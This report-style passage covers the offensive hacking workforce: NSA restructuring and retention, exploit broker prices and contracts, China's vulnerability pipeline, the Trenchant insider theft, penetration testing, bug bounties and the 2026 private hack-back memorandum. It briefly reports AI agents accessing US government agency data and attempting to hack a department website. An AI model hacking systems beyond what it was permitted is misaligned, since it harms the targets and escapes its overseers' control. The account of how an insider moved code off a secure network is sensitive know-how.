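Rudd has reversed part of NSA21. TAO got its name back in the summer of 2026, along with a new building. Tim Kosiba, TAO's former technical director and now the NSA's deputy director, led the change. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation, *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd called attracting and retaining talent a significant challenge and promised more flexible careers.

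In a much larger change, Rudd announced five mission centres in September, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. TAO, which comes under the global intelligence centre, was also due for a large budget increase from October, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a translation of a Washington Post story. The plan called for the centres to be fully operational by January 2027.

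Rudd said he might choose the centres' leaders from outside the agency, which worried some people connected to it. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* quotes a former official as saying the NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". If so, the agency is trying to regain some of the experience it lost a year earlier, when the government paid staff to leave.

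Restoring TAO may help because it answers a complaint that former hackers made. The wider reorganisation is riskier. The same former official said Rudd had admitted not knowing exactly how it would work and planned to make quick decisions that the agency could reverse. Staff have heard similar promises before. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that current and former officials consider NSA21 a failure and that the agency abandoned another plan, EVO25, which began around the start of 2025.

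### Workload and secrecy

Bloomberg reported in 2026 that the wars and the race to deal with AI models that can hack had both added to the strain on staff. In April Rudd asked for $11 million for the mental health of cyber personnel and warned of possible burnout. He has since ordered that they get eight hours of uninterrupted rest in every 24 and work no more than 12 hours at a stretch without a waiver. No public figures show how many people resign because of their hours.

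Bloomberg reported that at least 11 people who worked for the NSA or Cyber Command, including military personnel, civilians and contractors, died by suicide in the 12 months to September 2026. Leaders of the two organisations said in briefings that the evidence so far pointed to distinct and complex reasons, and some investigations were continuing.

Secrecy is another possible reason to leave. A researcher at a software company can publish a discovery, speak about it at a conference and become known for it, while an NSA hacker can't. The chance of recognition must appeal to some people, but none of the former employees in these reports gives it as their main reason for leaving. They complain that after Edward Snowden's leaks and the arrest of the contractor Harold Martin, new security rules made it harder to get at data, and the search for other leakers made colleagues suspicious of one another.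 Secrecy can also keep people at the agency, because it is harder to find another job when they can't describe their work to employers.

### What keeps people

Fewer than one in ten of the agency's hackers left each year in the late 2010s, a low rate by the standards of the technology industry. Many of those who stayed could presumably have earned far more elsewhere, so the job must have offered something besides pay.

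Part of the NSA's appeal is its legal authority. Its employees may break into foreign networks, which would be a crime for almost anyone else. Contractors can help, but some projects are open only to government employees. A former official told Matishak that this is one reason former members of Tailored Access Operations who now work as contractors might return. Private employers can't match the agency's legal authority, so it is probably the NSA's strongest advantage with operators. It matters less to vulnerability researchers, who can do similar work for a contractor or a software company.

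Former staff also talk about the mission. Daniel Ennis, who ran the agency's threat operations centre, said there were things people could do there that they couldn't do anywhere else, "for God and country". By then he had retired after 33 years and joined a private security firm, which suggests that people who stay for the mission may still move to private work after a full career. The mission's appeal also depends on the leadership, since people who think a reorganisation has made their work pointless have less reason to turn down a better salary.

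Colleagues may matter just as much. When the NSA set up a group chat for a TAO reunion in August 2026, hundreds of former members joined and swapped old jokes that perhaps ten of them would understand. But these friendships can also lead people to leave. A former employee said in 2018 that people "tend to quit in packs" once one of them reaches breaking point. Ellison Anne Williams, a senior researcher who left in 2016 to found the data-security company Enveil, hired more than ten people from the NSA.

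## How exploits are priced, sold and supplied to governments

Some people who leave agencies like the NSA later sell exploits to them. Their contacts are valuable because buyers don't advertise, and other researchers usually need a broker. Governments rely heavily on this market. According to DeSombre Bernsen, Google attributed about half of the zero-days it caught in use in 2023 and 2024 to companies that sell to governments. The true share could be higher or lower, since Google can only count the ones it catches.

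### From a flaw to the last payment

A single flaw in a phone's messaging app may not be enough to take control of the phone, so a freelance researcher who finds one writes an exploit for it and looks for other flaws to link with it in a chain. If she can't complete the chain, she can sell the part she has. Security Affairs reported that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, prices partial chains in proportion to complete ones.

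For a researcher selling an exploit, the manufacturer is the easiest buyer to find. Apple pays up to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to commercial spyware, and bonuses can more than double that, as Schneier noted in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). To sell to a government, she can approach a broker, or a contractor that already has a government contract. Export controls and secrecy agreements may limit her choice, and she can't easily check who she is dealing with. Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that foreign spies approach them at security conferences and pretend to work for one of the Five Eyes governments (the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

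The seller of an exploit has to prove that it works without revealing so much that the buyer could copy it without paying. Government customers often want its failure rate tested, because a failed attempt can leave traces on the target's device. The company that runs the tests may be a competitor of the seller, so it too might steal the exploit.

The buyer will probably want exclusive rights. Every extra user of an exploit makes it more likely that somebody will notice it, and once the manufacturer finds out, everyone loses the use of it. But the buyer can't verify that the seller hasn't sold it to anyone else. If the same exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller may have sold it twice, or another researcher may have found the same flaw independently, which people in the trade call a bug collision. DeSombre Bernsen found that collisions are becoming more common because so many researchers study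 the same few companies' products.

Contract terms seldom become public, but some did in the case of Peter Williams, an executive who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker called Operation Zero. According to court papers described in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025), he agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000, with further payments if it worked and he kept it up to date. He also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The price of another tool was $500,000, split into $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000.

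Paying in stages protects the buyer if the manufacturer fixes the flaw soon after the sale. It also gives the seller a reason to keep a promise of exclusivity, since a careless second customer could expose the exploit and end the remaining payments.

Exploit sales include maintenance because an ordinary software update can break an exploit even when the manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, and the seller then has to adjust the code. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the seller may find a way around the fix, but often the exploit becomes an n-day and loses most of its value to a buyer who wanted it for well-defended targets.

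In the United States, the government may cause that loss itself. It puts the vulnerabilities it buys through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to use a flaw or tell the manufacturer about it. An agency can get a waiver if its need is urgent enough.

### What buyers offer

Some brokers publish the prices they offer. Most of the Crowdfense figures below come from TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026), which surveyed public price lists early this year. The $9 million figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Zetter and Security Affairs give Operation Zero's prices, and *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* covers a newer broker, Advanced Security Solutions.

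| Buyer | What it wants | Published offer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | Phone chain delivered by text message, no user action | Up to $9 million |
| Crowdfense | iPhone chain, no user action | $5 million to $7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android chain, no user action | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | Chrome browser chain, one click | $2 million to $3 million |
| Advanced Security Solutions | Tools that can hack any smartphone | Up to $20 million |
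| Operation Zero (2023) | Mobile phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Operation Zero (2023) | SonicWall or FortiGate firewall | Up to $200,000 |
| Operation Zero (2023) | Microsoft Word | Up to $150,000 |

An exploit's price depends most on its target. Phone exploits are expensive because almost everyone carries a phone, and Apple and Google have made theirs very hard to break into. Firewall exploits are much cheaper, even though one firewall can give access to a whole company. Buyers also pay more for "zero-click" exploits, which work without the victim opening or tapping anything. An exploit that needs a click can fail if the victim is cautious, and a suspicious victim may show the message to an expert. Reliable exploits also sell for more because they are less likely to fail or be noticed.

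Top offers for iPhone exploits have risen by about 24% a year, from $1 million in 2015, when the broker Zerodium published one of the first price lists, to $7 million in Crowdfense's 2024 list. Demand has grown, and manufacturers' defences have made exploits slower to develop. An exploit might have taken days or weeks in the early 2000s, but DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees now expect six to eighteen months. In 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time, $2.5 million against $2 million. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, suggested that Android's improving security might be the reason. iPhone exploits are again priced higher in Crowdfense's list.

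These prices are offers, and a broker loses nothing by advertising a price for an exploit nobody brings in. High prices also attract researchers with something less valuable to sell. But Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs Operation Zero, told TechCrunch that rival brokers were probably paying more than their outdated lists suggested, SecurityWeek reported.

The few known sales are mostly far below the top offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, cites The Washington Post for a price of $900,000 for the tool that the Australian firm Azimuth made to unlock a terrorist's iPhone for the FBI in 2016. Williams's eight contracts were worth about $4 million in total. One was for $2 million, in line with a price Operation Zero had advertised, so the other seven averaged under $300,000. These prices may understate what a researcher could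 get, because some of the components he sold may not have been complete chains, and selling stolen goods under a false name weakened his bargaining position. Even so, a researcher can't count on getting $7 million.

### What a freelancer can expect to earn

Suppose a researcher spends a year on one project and has a 50% chance of producing an exploit that somebody would buy. There is a 20% chance that the manufacturer fixes the flaw before she can sell the exploit. Her chance of a sale that year is therefore 40%.

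Suppose also that she gets the $500,000 contract described above, with $300,000 at the start and two later payments of $100,000 if the exploit still works. If there is a 20% chance of a fix before each later payment, she can expect those payments to average $80,000 and $64,000. An average sale then brings in $444,000, and her expected income is 40% of that, or about $178,000 a year.

The table compares this with two other plans. In one, she doesn't know what her work is worth and sells it to the first middleman for $100,000, paid at once. In the other, she tries for a $2 million exploit, paid in the same 60/20/20 split. This takes 18 months and has only a 20% chance of success, before allowing for an early fix.

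| Plan | Chance of a sale per project | Expected income per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 exploit, 12 months | 40% | $40,000 |
| $500,000 exploit, 12 months | 40% | $178,000 |
| $2 million exploit, 18 months | 16% | $189,000 |

The success rates are guesses, and a better researcher would succeed more often. But under these assumptions, quadrupling the price hardly raises her income, because the harder project takes longer and usually fails. She would have a 71% chance of earning nothing in three years.

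A certified government hacker at grade 13 earns between about $155,000 and $197,000 a year, roughly what the $500,000 plan pays on average. The government employee is paid this every year and has a pension. The freelancer has a 60% chance of earning nothing in any given year and has to pay for her own equipment and insurance. To match the $400,000 private salary that Senator Gillibrand mentioned, she would need to make a sale in nine years out of ten. Trenchant, the company Williams worked for, paid him more than $775,000 in 2024, but he was running it by the end of that year, so his pay isn't a guide to what an ordinary researcher earns.

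Companies can reduce the risk of a year without a sale by employing several researchers. If four people each have a 40% chance of a sale in a given year, there is a 13% chance that none of them makes one. Even so, founders described "feast-or-famine" finances to DeSombre Bernsen, with one or two sales a year covering everyone's wages. She found that most vulnerability researchers leave the profession within ten years for safer security work. Those who stay tend to believe in the mission, want the money or love the challenge.

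### How the United States buys

DeSombre Bernsen's study, published by the Atlantic Council think tank in June 2025, is the most detailed public account of how governments obtain exploits. She reviewed existing literature and collected data on hacking contests, then conducted interviews between December 2024 and March 2025. The interviewees included founders of exploit companies, current and former officials, and specialists on China.

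She criticizes the American system mainly for costing too much. A former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, told her that a researcher who didn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and the final customer could then pay $750,000 to $1 million for it.

Middlemen do some useful work for that money. They find the customer, and they may have the security clearances and audited accounts that a small firm lacks.

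Secrecy adds to the cost. Some agencies won't tell companies which products they want to break into, so a company may spend a year on an exploit that nobody intends to buy. Other agencies have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted, though rising prices have probably made this less common. Several sellers said that a customer had objected to them offering an exploit to another part of the government. Joint purchases are also rare, because moving money between agencies takes so long.

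DeSombre Bernsen proposes a government-sponsored broker, based at a federally funded research centre, that would buy directly from small firms and foreign researchers. This could remove some of the mark-ups, but the broker would have to judge exploits well and pay quickly, and she says government purchasing is bad at paying quickly. Sellers would also need to trust the broker with their work.

### How China collects vulnerabilities

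The Chinese government gets many vulnerabilities without buying them on an open market. The supply starts with students, and universities offer them financial incentives to enter capture-the-flag contests. China's ten largest national contests attract over 11,000 participants on average, and government bodies and offensive companies recruit from them.

In 2018 the government effectively stopped Chinese hackers from travelling to contests abroad and required them to report to the authorities any vulnerabilities they found in domestic contests. Chinese participation in Pwn2Own, a leading international contest in which teams break into real products, fell to zero. A domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, began the same year. According to DeSombre Bernsen, its entries go straight to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, which has used them against Uyghurs and other minorities.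 If an entry isn't ready to use, the ministry passes it to private companies to finish.

A second source is the law, which since 2021 has required companies operating in China, including foreign ones, to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours of discovering them. The government encourages them to include code that demonstrates the flaw. It can therefore learn about a vulnerability, and how to use it, well before the manufacturer has released a fix. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software rather than to Chinese regulators. The regulators suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba for six months.

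The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs a national vulnerability database. Its partner companies and support units grew in number from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023 and 324 by March 2025. By then they had reported almost 4,000 vulnerabilities. In 2017 researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that the database delayed publishing flaws that were useful for the ministry's operations.

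China also gets more use out of each exploit. American agencies worry about detection and tend to stop using an exploit once somebody finds it. In China, an elite team may use an exploit first, and other groups get it later. In January 2021, a Chinese group began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a fix in March, and many more began using it the day after the release.

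The Chinese government still pays contractors. Leaked files from iSoon, a hacking company in Chengdu, show that it sold tools, stolen data and complete hacking operations to government clients. Its website listed more than 56 of these clients, many of them city and provincial police bureaus. One specialist told DeSombre Bernsen that the state underpays its hackers but gives them a lot of freedom, including some leeway to commit crimes outside China.

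### How well the interviews support the study

The study's appendix lists 27 interviewees. Based on their job descriptions, at least seven founded or work for companies that sell research or services in this field, and about six specialise in China. None is described as a broker or as working for the Chinese government or a Chinese company.

Middlemen probably do raise the price of exploits, since both buyers and sellers said so. But both sides dislike paying middlemen, and the study has no broker's account of what the mark-up covers, so the complaint is less certain than it sounds. The size of the mark-up is less certain still, because $100,000 turning into $1 million is one former official's example of what could happen to an uninformed seller.

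Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, called the American part of the study excellent and the Chinese part less insightful, because it describes what Americans think about China. The criticism is fair, although he acknowledged that interviewing Chinese experts would be difficult at the moment. The Chinese part also uses some evidence that doesn't depend on American opinion, such as the iSoon leak and China's published regulations, so it is more reliable on how China collects vulnerabilities than on how good the resulting operations are.

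The comparison between contests is the weakest. DeSombre Bernsen compares the 11,000 participants in a typical large Chinese contest with 2,000 in the US Cyber Open, which the American government supports. But most American students compete in contests run by companies, universities and conferences. The United States had 16,774 teams registered on CTFtime, the main Western website for such contests, more than any other country. Chinese contests may still train more people, but the two participation figures mostly show that the Chinese government sponsors contests on a larger scale, not that China has more people who can write a phone exploit.

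The figure of 4,000 reported vulnerabilities calls for similar caution, because most software flaws are useless for espionage. The study is also inconsistent about elite talent. It first estimates that the number of people who could learn to exploit zero-days well is in the low hundreds, then gives the same number for people who already do it consistently.

Many interviewees would also benefit from the study's recommendations, which include bigger budgets for buying exploits and more help for small research firms. DeSombre Bernsen discloses that one interviewee is her husband, who ran a DARPA programme that she recommends expanding. The recommendations may still be right, but these interests are a reason to seek other evidence before accepting that the United States needs to spend more. There is stronger evidence that US purchasing is slow and wasteful, because officials who do the buying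 said so too.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Williams's background made him look like a safe person to trust with exploits. He worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). He then joined Linchpin Labs, founded by former Australian intelligence officers and researchers from Five Eyes agencies. The American defence contractor L3Harris bought Linchpin and Azimuth in 2018 and combined them into Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies.

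In April 2022 Williams created an email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero. Over the next three years he sold it eight exploit components. Trenchant kept its code on a network that was not connected to the internet, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see everything on the network, including its activity logs. He copied the code to a portable hard drive, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that could identify him or Trenchant.

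According to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company had just made Williams its general manager, and it put him in charge of the internal investigation. Trenchant later fired a developer who worked under him. Colleagues said the company suspected the developer of stealing Chrome exploits, but he told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to them. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the developer took the blame.

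He kept selling during the FBI's own investigation. In June 2025 he signed the $500,000 contract and delivered the code. A few days later he met FBI agents and explained how an insider might get code off the secure network, describing the method he had used himself. In August the agents showed him copies of his contracts and cryptocurrency receipts, and he confessed.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervision, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He also had to give up $1.3 million, his house, and a collection of watches and jewellery. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million of the $35 million prosecutors wanted,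 Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

Williams estimated that two of the eight tools were worth $35 million to Trenchant. He had agreed to sell one of them for about $240,000 plus later payments. A company with several government customers can earn money from a tool for years, whereas Williams was selling stolen parts to a broker that planned to resell them. He kept selling after he noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero.

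His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. The second claim is hard to accept, given his background and the fact that Operation Zero publicly named the Russian government as a customer. Prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the most.

The US government imposed sanctions on the day of the sentencing. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reported that they covered Zelenyuk, his company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero, and five associated people and entities. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) noted that this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The sanctions won't stop Operation Zero from selling to Russian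 agencies, but they may discourage Western researchers, who now risk punishment for dealing with it.

Better vetting when Williams was hired would probably not have caught him, because he had worked in intelligence for years and began stealing about six years after he joined the company. Monitoring his finances might not have worked either. He spent more than $718,000 on holidays, but this was not obviously suspicious because he earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant while he was stealing from it. Colleagues might have noticed the burnout, depression and money worries that his lawyer and family described, but these problems are common and would not by themselves have shown that he was selling secrets to Russia.

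Ordinary controls would have had a better chance. Trenchant could have required a second person to approve any copying from the secure network and had someone outside his control check the logs. It should have assigned the investigation to someone without access to the stolen code. These precautions are inconvenient in a small company where everyone knows one another, and people in this trade rely heavily on personal reputation because they can check so little else. One case isn't enough to tell how common such thefts are. Zetter writes that earlier sellers of this kind were generally independent researchers offering their own work to countries friendly with the United States.

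### Is AI making exploits cheaper?

AI models can now find software flaws and write exploits for some of them. Published offers for exploits haven't fallen, although more supply should lower prices. Crowdfense's top prices in early 2026 were the same as in 2024, at $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits. This is weak evidence that AI hasn't lowered prices, because brokers rarely update their lists, so a change in the market could take a year or more to appear, and the models have improved considerably since early 2026.

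Pwn2Own Ireland paid out $1.2 million in 2026, SecurityWeek reported, so organisers still find working exploits worth paying for. But contest prizes don't settle the question either, because organisers set them in advance and competitors can use AI. The targets included AI infrastructure and coding tools, so AI is also adding to the products researchers can attack.

The effect may show up first in how long exploits last. ForkLog reports that by the mid-2020s, faster updates from Apple and Google had already shortened the useful life of exploits and made brokers' business riskier. Manufacturers can also use AI to find flaws. Huawei has run an automated bug-finding tool on Linux since 2021, and most of the tool's contributions fix previously unknown vulnerabilities. In 2026 Apple fixed 286 vulnerabilities in one round of iPhone and Mac updates, according to SecurityWeek. It is unclear from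 that total how many AI found, but any of the fixes could have made an existing exploit useless.

The freelancer's expected income shows why the outcome is hard to predict. If AI halves the time she needs, she can finish two projects a year and expect to earn about $355,000. If it also doubles the risk that the flaw is fixed at each stage, from 20% to 40%, her expected income falls to about $238,000. If buyers also pay half as much per exploit, it falls to $119,000, a third less than she started with, even though she finishes twice as many projects.

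Researchers who mainly find simple flaws have the most to lose. A buyer whose exploits often stop working needs people who can link flaws into a dependable chain, repair it after an update and replace it quickly. Demand will therefore probably move towards those skills, though the 2026 price lists are not detailed enough to confirm this. The skills may not stay scarce for long, because INGOTS, the DARPA programme that DeSombre Bernsen's husband ran, aims to automate building and modifying exploit chains as well.

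## Penetration testing firms and government-approved private hacking

Most people who hack for a living outside government never sell an exploit. Many work for penetration testing firms, where beginners often learn the trade and former government hackers can keep hacking legally. In August 2026, the US government began setting up a programme in which private companies would hack foreign criminals on its behalf.

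### How a commercial test runs

Suppose a chain of clinics wants to test its new booking website. It signs a contract with a testing firm, and they agree on a scope that lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and the dates. The clinics might exclude the live patient database. The scope also limits what the client can learn, because testers who notice a weak spot outside it have to leave it alone.

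The firm then gets written permission from someone entitled to give it. Without permission, the test would usually be a crime. The firm may need more than one signature, since the clinics might rent their servers from one company and their booking software from another. The client also names someone the testers can phone if a system stops working.

A routine test usually takes days or a few weeks. Automated scanners look for known flaws, and the testers check the results by hand, discard false alarms and look for mistakes that scanners miss. For example, a scanner may miss a flaw that lets one patient open another's appointment, because the website produces no error.

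The firm's report ranks the weaknesses by seriousness, gives evidence for each and suggests repairs. After the clinics make the repairs, the testers retest the site. They normally check only the weaknesses in the report, so a clean retest doesn't prove the site is secure.

### What a red team does differently

A red team starts with a goal, such as reaching the clinics' payroll system, and has more freedom in how it gets there. Only a few managers know about the exercise, so the security staff react as they would to a real attack. The team may ignore dozens of flaws that a penetration test would list, because it needs only one way in. The client learns whether its staff would notice an intruder and how quickly they would respond.

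Penetration testing can be very expensive. The former head of CyberAgency, a red-team firm that worked for NATO governments, writes in *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* (2026) that its engagements lasted 12 to 24 months and cost "a million or two". The team found its own zero-days and wrote the exploits. He contrasts this with the automated "checkbox exercise" that he says many companies now buy as a penetration test. He may be a little generous to his own firm, but the top and bottom of this market do differ.

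Interviewees in *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, complained that buyers struggle to tell good firms from bad ones and choose cheap ones. AI has made the firms harder to tell apart by helping weak ones write convincing bids. Some companies also win red-team contracts they lack the skills for, then subcontract the work to specialists, so clients need to ask who will do the work.

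Regulators create much of the demand for penetration testing. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, for example, has financial firms undergo tests that imitate real attackers. Interviewees thought such rules had improved defences, but some worried that standard tests would push prices down and leave less room for creativity.

### What a certificate proves

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is one of the best-known certificates for individual testers. Candidates get almost 24 hours to break into several machines on a practice network, and another day to write a report. Someone who passes can exploit known kinds of weakness under time pressure and explain the results. The exam doesn't require a zero-day, and no security team tries to catch the candidate.

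CREST, a non-profit body that began in the UK, accredits testing companies and examines individuals. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs CHECK, a scheme that approves companies to test government and other critical systems and requires qualified people to lead the work. These schemes give a client some assurance about a company's methods and handling of confidential data, but much less about whether its testers could get past a good defender.

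The employers DSIT interviewed valued certificates in experienced candidates mainly because regulated testing requires them. They cared more about the tools and blog posts candidates had published and the vulnerabilities they had discovered. For red-team jobs, they wanted at least six years in the industry. One preferred people with chemistry or engineering degrees, or former photographers, to cybersecurity graduates. Firms often hired on the recommendation of someone they trusted, which makes it hard for talented outsiders to get noticed.

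Requiring certificates can also exclude good people. The certificates needed for regulated testing last only two or three years, and interviewees said many professionals would rather not repeat the process.

### Pay

Official figures don't report pay for penetration testing separately. In its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for information security analysts at $124,910 in May 2024 and counts about 183,000 jobs. But many of these analysts defend networks, and the government classifies penetration testers in a separate, catch-all group of computer jobs. The figures also leave out most self-employed people's earnings.

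Even so, these figures suggest that not everyone doubles their salary by leaving government. A certified government hacker at grade 12 starts at about $130,000, slightly more than the median analyst earns.

Many British testing firms told DSIT that they struggled to compete with salaries in the United States. They tried to keep staff by offering interesting projects, remote work, conference trips and a cap on billable hours. Specialists in cloud security, malware development and avoiding detection were especially hard to afford.

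### What 18 British interviews found about AI

In December 2024, DSIT hired Prism Infosec, a security-testing company, to do the study. The company approached 294 organisations and interviewed senior people at 18 of them between January and 1 March 2025. Seventeen had red teams or did vulnerability research. They included the consultancies PwC and Accenture, and the banks Starling and Santander, which have in-house teams. The other, Balliskit, made hacking tools. DSIT had also wanted to hear from hackers for hire and companies that sell intrusions as a service, but Prism Infosec could not find any to interview.

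Only 6% of the organisations took part, so the results can't represent the whole industry. The interviewer was a possible competitor, and interviewees wouldn't say much about the private AI models some of them were building. The study may therefore understate what the most advanced firms were doing.

Almost every interviewee doubted that AI could run a red-team operation. They used it to write code and documents and thought it might suggest routes for an attack, but they wanted a person to decide and act. They said AI models made things up, had learned from public hacking techniques that security products already recognised, and had little information about how defenders detect attacks. Firms were also reluctant to send the very confidential data they handle to a public model, and clients weren't asking for AI.

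One interviewee disagreed sharply, describing a few gifted people, working privately, whose AI systems could take a compiled program and produce half a dozen critical findings that "work every time". Others were trying AI for code review and fuzzing (feeding a program many varied inputs to see whether any cause errors).

Later models have made the main technical judgement out of date, because AI agents can now carry out whole intrusions. Nextgov/FCW reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. An assistant that only suggests attack routes could not have done that, so the one interviewee who told a frightening story was closer to the truth than the majority.

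The business objections have held up better. A bank may still refuse to expose its weaknesses to an outside model, however capable. Someone also has to take responsibility for the damage if an agent acts outside the agreed scope, and a more capable agent can do more damage.

The interviewees' worry about beginners looks more serious now. People used to learn by doing routine tests for several years before joining a red team. If AI does those tests, firms will need another way to train people, and clients may get consultants who are too inexperienced to warn them that a plan is unsafe. Interviewees also noticed staff using AI to pretend to know things they didn't. Many firms preferred to hire curious juniors and train them, which is sensible, but somebody has to pay for the training if clients no longer pay for junior testers' work.

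### Bug bounties

Bug bounties let people start without an employer. A company publishes a list of products outsiders may test and the rewards it offers. Its staff, or a platform such as HackerOne, check each report and pay according to how serious the flaw is. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so a tester can spend a week finding one and earn nothing.

HackerOne said it paid out $81 million in the year to mid-2025. That is $135 for each of the roughly 600,000 users it had reported in 2020. Many of those accounts are inactive, so a serious bounty hunter can expect to earn more. But income is very uneven. In 2019 a 19-year-old from Argentina became the first person to earn a total of $1 million through the platform, while most users earned little or nothing.

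AI lets people write professional-looking vulnerability reports with almost no effort, but an expert still has to spend time checking each one. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program used in many other products, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 for this reason. More than 15% of the reports his volunteers checked had once described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He hoped that removing the reward would lead people to send fewer worthless reports.

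Yet AI was also finding real flaws. In 2025 a researcher sent curl a long list of problems found by AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. The same year XBOW, an automated testing system, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking, though people checked its reports before submitting them. AI makes bounty work more productive for those who can tell a real flaw from a plausible false one. Beginners who can't may have a harder time, because companies receive so many bad reports and because the simple flaws beginners might have found are also the easiest for a machine to find first.

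### The August 2026 memorandum

Penetration testers and bug bounty hunters need the owner's permission to hack a system. Under a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August 2026, the government could authorise American companies to hack foreign criminal groups without that permission. This was a fairly abrupt change. After the administration published its cyber strategy in March, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said he was not talking about companies conducting offensive campaigns, CyberScoop reported.

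The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers surveillance operations, in which a company secretly enters a system to collect information, and effects operations, in which it disrupts, damages or destroys systems or data. The National Coordination Center runs the programme, under one director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

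Suppose a bank has information about the servers of a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment. The bank can share this with a participating company under a commercial agreement. The company must already have passed vetting and signed a contract with one of the two departments. It then proposes an operation, and officials check that the target qualifies and that the operation wouldn't interfere with another agency's work. If the operation might affect Americans' legal rights, the Justice Department reviews it and seeks court permission where the law requires it. The company can't act until it receives written approval for that particular operation.

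A company that accidentally targets an American or a system in the United States has to stop and report the mistake. The departments can also choose to require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. That sum is a much larger burden for a ten-person research firm than for a large defence contractor.

The directors can't approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that amount to a use of force under international law. The text doesn't specify whether anyone more senior could approve such operations, as Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*.

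The memorandum excludes as targets only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates this limit when it says the memorandum forbids going after groups associated with a state. The former CyberAgency head's reading fits the text better. He notes that iSoon, the Chinese contractor that hacked for the government and also on its own initiative, would qualify as a target. A company could therefore end up attacking people who work for Chinese or Russian intelligence part of the time, and their governments might treat that as an American attack.

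Operating procedures were due on 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still arranging the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. No public version is known, and parts may stay secret because the procedures have to follow a classified annex.

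### Is it a good way to fight cybercrime?

Americans lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to the administration. Many of the criminals live in countries that won't arrest them, and they often rebuild within weeks when a company takes down their servers. More people working on the problem could help. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which would be easier to control than attacks on their networks.

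But companies would propose the operations they hope to be paid for. Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, called the plan "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats", according to CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026). Written approval reduces this risk only if officials have the time and knowledge to reject bad proposals. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology also doubted that the programme could increase the number of operations while ensuring that none ruined a planned indictment, according to the institute's panel summary, *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

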